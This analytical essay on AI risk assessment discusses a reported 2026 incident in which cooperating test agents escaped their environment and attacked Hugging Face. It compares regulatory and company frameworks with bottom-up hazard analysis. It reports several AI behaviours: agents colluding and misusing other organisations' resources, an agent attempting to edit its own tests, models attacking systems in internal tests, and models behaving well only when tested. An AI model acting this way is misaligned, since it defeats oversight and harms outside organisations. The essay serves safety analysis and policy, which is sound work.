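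The incident also shows how a clean test record can mislead. Suppose a developer had run 10,000 tests, each with one agent, and no agent had attacked an outside company. The upper limit on the chance of an attack would be 3 in 10,000 per test, but only for agents working alone. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Once the agents could share what they learned, their attempts were no longer independent, so the limit from the single-agent tests would not apply.

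The incident spans more than one row of the matrix. Agents that cheat on tests were a known known, and large-scale cooperation between them was at most a known unknown. The full scenario may have been an unknown unknown, though someone inside a company could have considered it without publishing. Analysts should therefore divide a surprising event into its parts before deciding whether anyone could have foreseen it.

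### The dispute over foreseeability

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

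*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident" when announcing it in July. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

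The two sides are partly describing different things, since an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents can be unprecedented even if an escape from a test environment was foreseeable. OpenAI does not deny in its reply that the general problem was known, and if every major lab had identified it, that supports California's claim of foreseeability. The reply better addresses the separate question of whether OpenAI was unusually careless. Other evidence suggests that the scale of the event surprised people. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the event surprised OpenAI officials, and KQED quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who found it "mind-blowing" that the agents had acted autonomously.

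But the officials' surprise does not show that the event was unforeseeable, since people can be surprised by something that their own records suggested. The most important evidence is what OpenAI knew before July. METR's investigation covered dates from June 26 because there had been precursors to the main incident, which is consistent with California's allegation of missed signs. Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether those signs were clear enough at the time.

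California also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That total is relevant to how safe OpenAI's testing is overall, but only incidents OpenAI knew about before the attack could have helped it foresee such an attack.

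Even a modest number of earlier escapes could have justified precautions. Suppose a developer had recorded 20 escapes and judged that each further one had a 2% chance of leading to an attack on another company. If the escapes were independent, the chance of at least one attack in the next 20 would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The developer could decide that this was too high without predicting the target, the number of agents or their motive.

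According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI said after the attack that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. A trigger is meant to produce this kind of reassessment, but this one came after Hugging Face had already contained the attack. An earlier escape from the test environment could have been the trigger if OpenAI had noticed it and had decided beforehand that one escape was enough to prompt a reassessment.

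## Comparing the results with top-down frameworks

Most rules for advanced AI are top-down frameworks, which start from a fixed list of risks or capability thresholds. The electricity company did not train the model its agent uses, so these rules apply to the model's supplier.

### What the frameworks contain

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part for the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. A developer that signs the Code must always assess four risks:

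- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

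For each systemic risk, the developer writes scenarios, models how the harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The developer then compares the model with risk tiers, adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The Code calls for "state of the art" modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define which methods meet that standard. A developer could therefore submit a full fault tree or just a rating such as "moderate".

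California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

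The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to large-scale harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, this means death or serious injury to more than 50 people; $1 billion in damage also qualifies. The harm must come from an incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law requires both the large-scale harm and one of these kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives.

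AI companies also have their own frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in early December, sets four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- AI with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
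- AI that automates research in important fields, for example by doubling the pace of AI progress

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt itself alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Under the stricter first version of the policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

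The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code with company frameworks, including OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Google DeepMind's covers similar areas and adds harmful manipulation and misalignment. Both require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. Either company may have revised its framework since.

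The MIT AI Risk Repository is a catalogue that imposes no duties. It sorts risks into seven broad domains, such as misinformation and AI system safety. Jackson and colleagues note that it has a large number of entries, many of which overlap.

| Source | Starting point | What an assessment produces |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Four named risks, plus any others the developer finds | A decision on whether to proceed, and safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
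| SB 53 | A definition of catastrophic risk | Public reports and notices to the state |
| Company frameworks | Capability thresholds | A finding that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, with safeguards to match |
| MIT repository | A catalogue of risks | A category |
| Electricity company's analysis | One agent and the controls around it | Scenarios with causes that somebody can fix |

### Eight hazards from the electricity company

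The next table compares eight of the company's hazards with these lists. Some of the matches are debatable.

| Hazard | EU Code's four named risks | SB 53 | Anthropic's thresholds | MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent swaps "open" and "close" | None | No | None | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Agent edits the tests | Loss of control | Only if large-scale harm follows | None at this scale | AI pursuing its own goals |
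| Outsider forges a switch bulletin | None, unless the forger also uses AI | No | None | Security vulnerabilities |
| Tests and reviewer rely on the same explanation | None | No | None | Overreliance |
| Stop order takes 75 minutes to work | None | No | None | No clear match |
| Two correct changes keep a switch from closing | None | No | None | No clear match |
| Nobody can still write control software by hand | Loss of control, arguably | No | None | Overreliance |
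| Ten companies install the same fault in one week | None | No | None | Lack of capability or robustness |

Six of the eight fall outside the Code's named risks, and none clearly reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds. Most of them fit a category in the MIT repository, but the category helps little in practice. For example, the company cannot learn from "lack of robustness" which type of switch its tests fail to cover. The late stop order and the two correct changes are hard to place anywhere, because they come from timing and interaction, and the repository mostly classifies risks by the kind of harm or failure.

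Some of these gaps are deliberate. The Code covers AI models and leaves complete AI systems to other laws, although developers should consider any software and safeguards around a model that they can reasonably foresee. An outage in 40,000 homes is also far smaller than the disasters these frameworks are meant to prevent.

The forged bulletin is a more serious omission. If a lasting outage costs $10 million, a forged bulletin that causes 25 times as many home-hours of outage might cost $250 million. The same forgery at ten companies would then cost $2.5 billion, well above SB 53's threshold. It would probably still not count as a catastrophic risk, because a deceived agent has not launched a cyberattack, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control.

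The Code's wider search might identify the fault that spreads to ten companies, since it threatens critical infrastructure on a large scale. However, the Code also requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A weaker model could misread an old naming convention just as easily, so a developer could reasonably drop the fault from the list.

### Risks that the company would never find

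The company's analysis has larger gaps of its own. Someone could use the same underlying model to design a pathogen or run a propaganda campaign. Thieves could copy the model from the supplier's computers, or the supplier could use it to speed up the development of a more dangerous successor. None of these scenarios involves the company's tests, reviewers or switches, so an FMEA or STPA of the agent would not identify them.

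More work would not solve this problem, because even if the company widened its boundary to include hospitals and other electricity companies, its analysts would still have no reason to ask about pathogens. If a thousand customers each did an excellent analysis of their own agent, they would all still miss the most dangerous use of the model.

### Missing responsibilities in published frameworks

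Carlucci and colleagues examined the top-down frameworks with a bottom-up method called systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA). Analysts use it to find gaps in an early description of how people intend to control a system. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate.

AI developers do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic company, drawing on safety frameworks, risk reports, legislation and the reports that accompany new models. Where they found no controller named in these sources, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. They then compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each one as evidenced, violated or unknown.

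They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The sources were fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement, so most of the items there concerned whether a control was adequate, for example whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of code. There was much less information about who sets the rules. Four responsibilities had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on access
- assessing catastrophic risk and preparing quarterly summaries
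- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of an agent
- reporting incidents

The law already requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for them.

For another four controls, including access limits and the list of commands an agent may run, the sources named who enforces the rules but not who writes them. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, so they could miss a gradual loosening of those rules. The sources also named someone with authority to expand an agent's use before an audit, but nobody with authority to reduce it.

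Carlucci and colleagues stress that the owners may exist even where the companies' public documents don't name them. The results are therefore most useful as a source of questions for a regulator. For example, a regulator could ask who can order a pause, and a company that knows should be able to answer in one line.

The electricity company could check its own procedures in the same way. Suppose the operations manager can exempt urgent repairs from the checks under these procedures, but nobody is responsible for withdrawing exemptions. If exemptions spread from 1% to 5% of changes, the yearly chance of a lasting outage would rise from 1.5% to 3.5%, even with independent checks.

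Published frameworks cannot show whether this kind of drift is happening. Carlucci and colleagues recommend regularly reporting operating figures, such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number and age of exemptions. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

### The case for fixed lists

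A fixed list directs a team's attention to the worst outcomes, including those it would not think of itself. It also saves work. If 1,000 companies use the same model and each spends 90 hours analysing its own agent, they spend 90,000 hours in total, while the developer can test the model's knowledge of weapons once for all of them. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations, and developers can skip parts of the process for a model no more dangerous than one they have already assessed.

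Fixed lists can also create clear duties. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a critical incident even if there is no agreed way to calculate its probability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Code could meaningfully improve AI safety if enough developers adopt it. But the STECA results show that a company can have a clear duty without any particular person being responsible for it.

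Another advantage is that regulators can compare developers by asking them all the same questions. This advantage is smaller in practice because the definitions differ. An accident that killed 100 people would exceed SB 53's threshold, but Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment.

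### Criticisms and replies

In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues criticised company frameworks for sorting complex risks into a few coarse categories. They thought the frameworks focused on misuse and a few technical abilities and neglected interactions between capabilities or between systems. They also objected that testing current abilities gives little warning of a sudden jump in ability. Their other objections were that companies treat further scaling as the default and that most companies assess themselves without numerical limits.

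Newer texts address some of these objections. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a numerical test and covers both expected and observed progress. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. The Code requires developers to estimate when they will reach the next risk tier and to account for capabilities that improve after an assessment.

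The objection about interactions is harder to answer. The Code lists "colluding" with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk, a year before agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face. But a developer could consider collusion in general terms without checking whether agents in separate tests can exchange messages. Finding that route requires studying the particular test environment.

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, object that analyses of capabilities often leave out who would attack, whom they would attack and how the harm would follow. The Code partly meets this objection by requiring scenarios and estimates of harm. However, it requires developers to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and lets them choose whether to include risk estimates in the tiers. A developer could model the harm carefully and still base its decision mainly on a capability score.

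Supporters of thresholds can reply that developers can measure a capability before release, whereas nobody can measure how often a hostile state will misuse the model. A cautious threshold lets developers act before anyone has data on the harm. This is a good reason to use capabilities as an early warning, but it does not help a developer choose between two safeguards.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. When the law passed, only a handful of models exceeded that figure, but the experts who led the Code's drafting warned that hundreds might do so within a few years.

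### Joining the two approaches

The Code already accommodates bottom-up work. Its named risks can serve as the starting categories, and methods such as STPA and event trees can produce the scenarios and estimates. METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the Code and written for a hypothetical developer, that combines risk identification, analysis and acceptance in one document.

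For the agent that tries to edit its tests, the supplier starts with the category "loss of control", and the electricity company can provide a scenario and some numbers. The company blocked 12 attempts in a year and expects 0.12 successful edits a year. If 500 customers had similar records, the supplier should expect about 60 successful edits a year, even though the problem may look minor to each customer. The supplier could then change the model's training, which no customer can do. The Code requires developers to monitor models after release and suggests collecting this kind of information through incident forms and user feedback.

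A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, can connect the detailed analysis to a decision. The company's main claim might be that lasting outages will be rarer than a chosen limit. The supporting claims could be that the analysts have found the important hazards, that the checks fail independently and that the reversal procedure works. An FMEA, a test with planted faults and records of monthly drills would supply the evidence.

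A safety case cannot replace the search for hazards. Touzet and colleagues explain that a safety case author looks for the smallest body of evidence that makes a credible argument, while a scenario analyst looks for all the important ways in which harm could occur. A safety case can therefore be persuasive even if nobody examined some routes to harm. Its author may also replace a claim they cannot test with a similar one they can test. For instance, the company might show that the reviewer catches planted faults when it needs to know whether the reviewer catches the agent's own faults.

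Wisakanto and colleagues add that safety case authors can draw a conveniently narrow boundary around the system, and that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the company is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 60% sure all ten are true. To be 95% sure of the whole case, it would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim. Touzet and colleagues cite the engineer Nancy Leveson's suggestion that safety case authors try to show the system is unsafe, which would make a safety case more like a hazard analysis.

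### Fixed requirements and probabilities

Older industries have faced a similar choice between fixed rules and open-ended analysis. Touzet and colleagues compared five of them and found that each combines probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet no matter how unlikely the accident is.

| Industry | Fixed element | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand listed accidents, such as a major coolant pipe break, even if a safety system also fails | Estimates for thousands of accident sequences |
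| Aviation | An aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff | A matrix of likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known vulnerabilities, largely without regard to likelihood | Simulations of financial loss |
| Finance | Banks must undergo stress tests for a severe recession or market fall | Limits on the probability of large losses |
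| Submarines | The US Navy requires verifiable evidence that a hull is watertight and the submarine can recover from flooding | Selective use for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

Cybersecurity fits the pattern least well, because a severity score is not a requirement a system must meet. The other four industries differ in how much they rely on probabilities. Banks rely mainly on them, while the US Navy does not accept probability estimates as evidence for certifying submarines, because nobody can verify them.

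Touzet and colleagues conclude that advanced AI needs both elements, and that for some harms the probability must be zero. They acknowledge that developers cannot currently guarantee this. A general-purpose model can behave in too many ways for anyone to list all the credible accidents, and it may find ways around a rule. Nobody can safely test a full loss of control either. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

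A probability of zero is a stricter standard than these industries meet. Even in nuclear power, passing a fixed test shows only that a plant can withstand the listed accidents. A more modest requirement is possible now if it applies to the system around the model. The electricity company could assume that the agent writes the worst change it can and that both checks approve it, then require that the fault reach no more than five of the 60 substations. It could meet this requirement with slower installation and an immediate stop order, provided the fault showed up in the first report on switch behaviour. This would not require anyone to understand the model's internal workings. The company would still need to estimate the probability of a fault that stays hidden until every substation has it.

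### What developers disclosed in 2026

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which combines a safety case with an analysis of specific pathways to harm. Its section on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment.

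One of the claims shows why independence matters for arguments as well as safeguards. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. It offers four arguments, each of which supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on its own. Together they can justify the stronger conclusion if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could undermine more than one of them, and Anthropic lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of its analysis.

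According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including three models that carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Revising an assessment in response to incidents is better than leaving it fixed, but readers cannot tell from the labels whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

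In November, Anthropic reported crossing its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that bases this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The threshold concerns a doubling of that rate. If the effective computing power behind AI normally grew ninefold each year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate, which is two years' progress in one. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic identified no particular accident in making the decision, so it would still need scenarios to work out which of these safeguards matters most.

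There is less public evidence that developers use the older engineering methods on their most advanced models. The headings in the misalignment section of Anthropic's report mention threat models and pathways, but not FMEA, fault trees or STPA. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues were still recommending that developers apply systems-level safety methods to the AI they use internally. Some developers may already do so privately.
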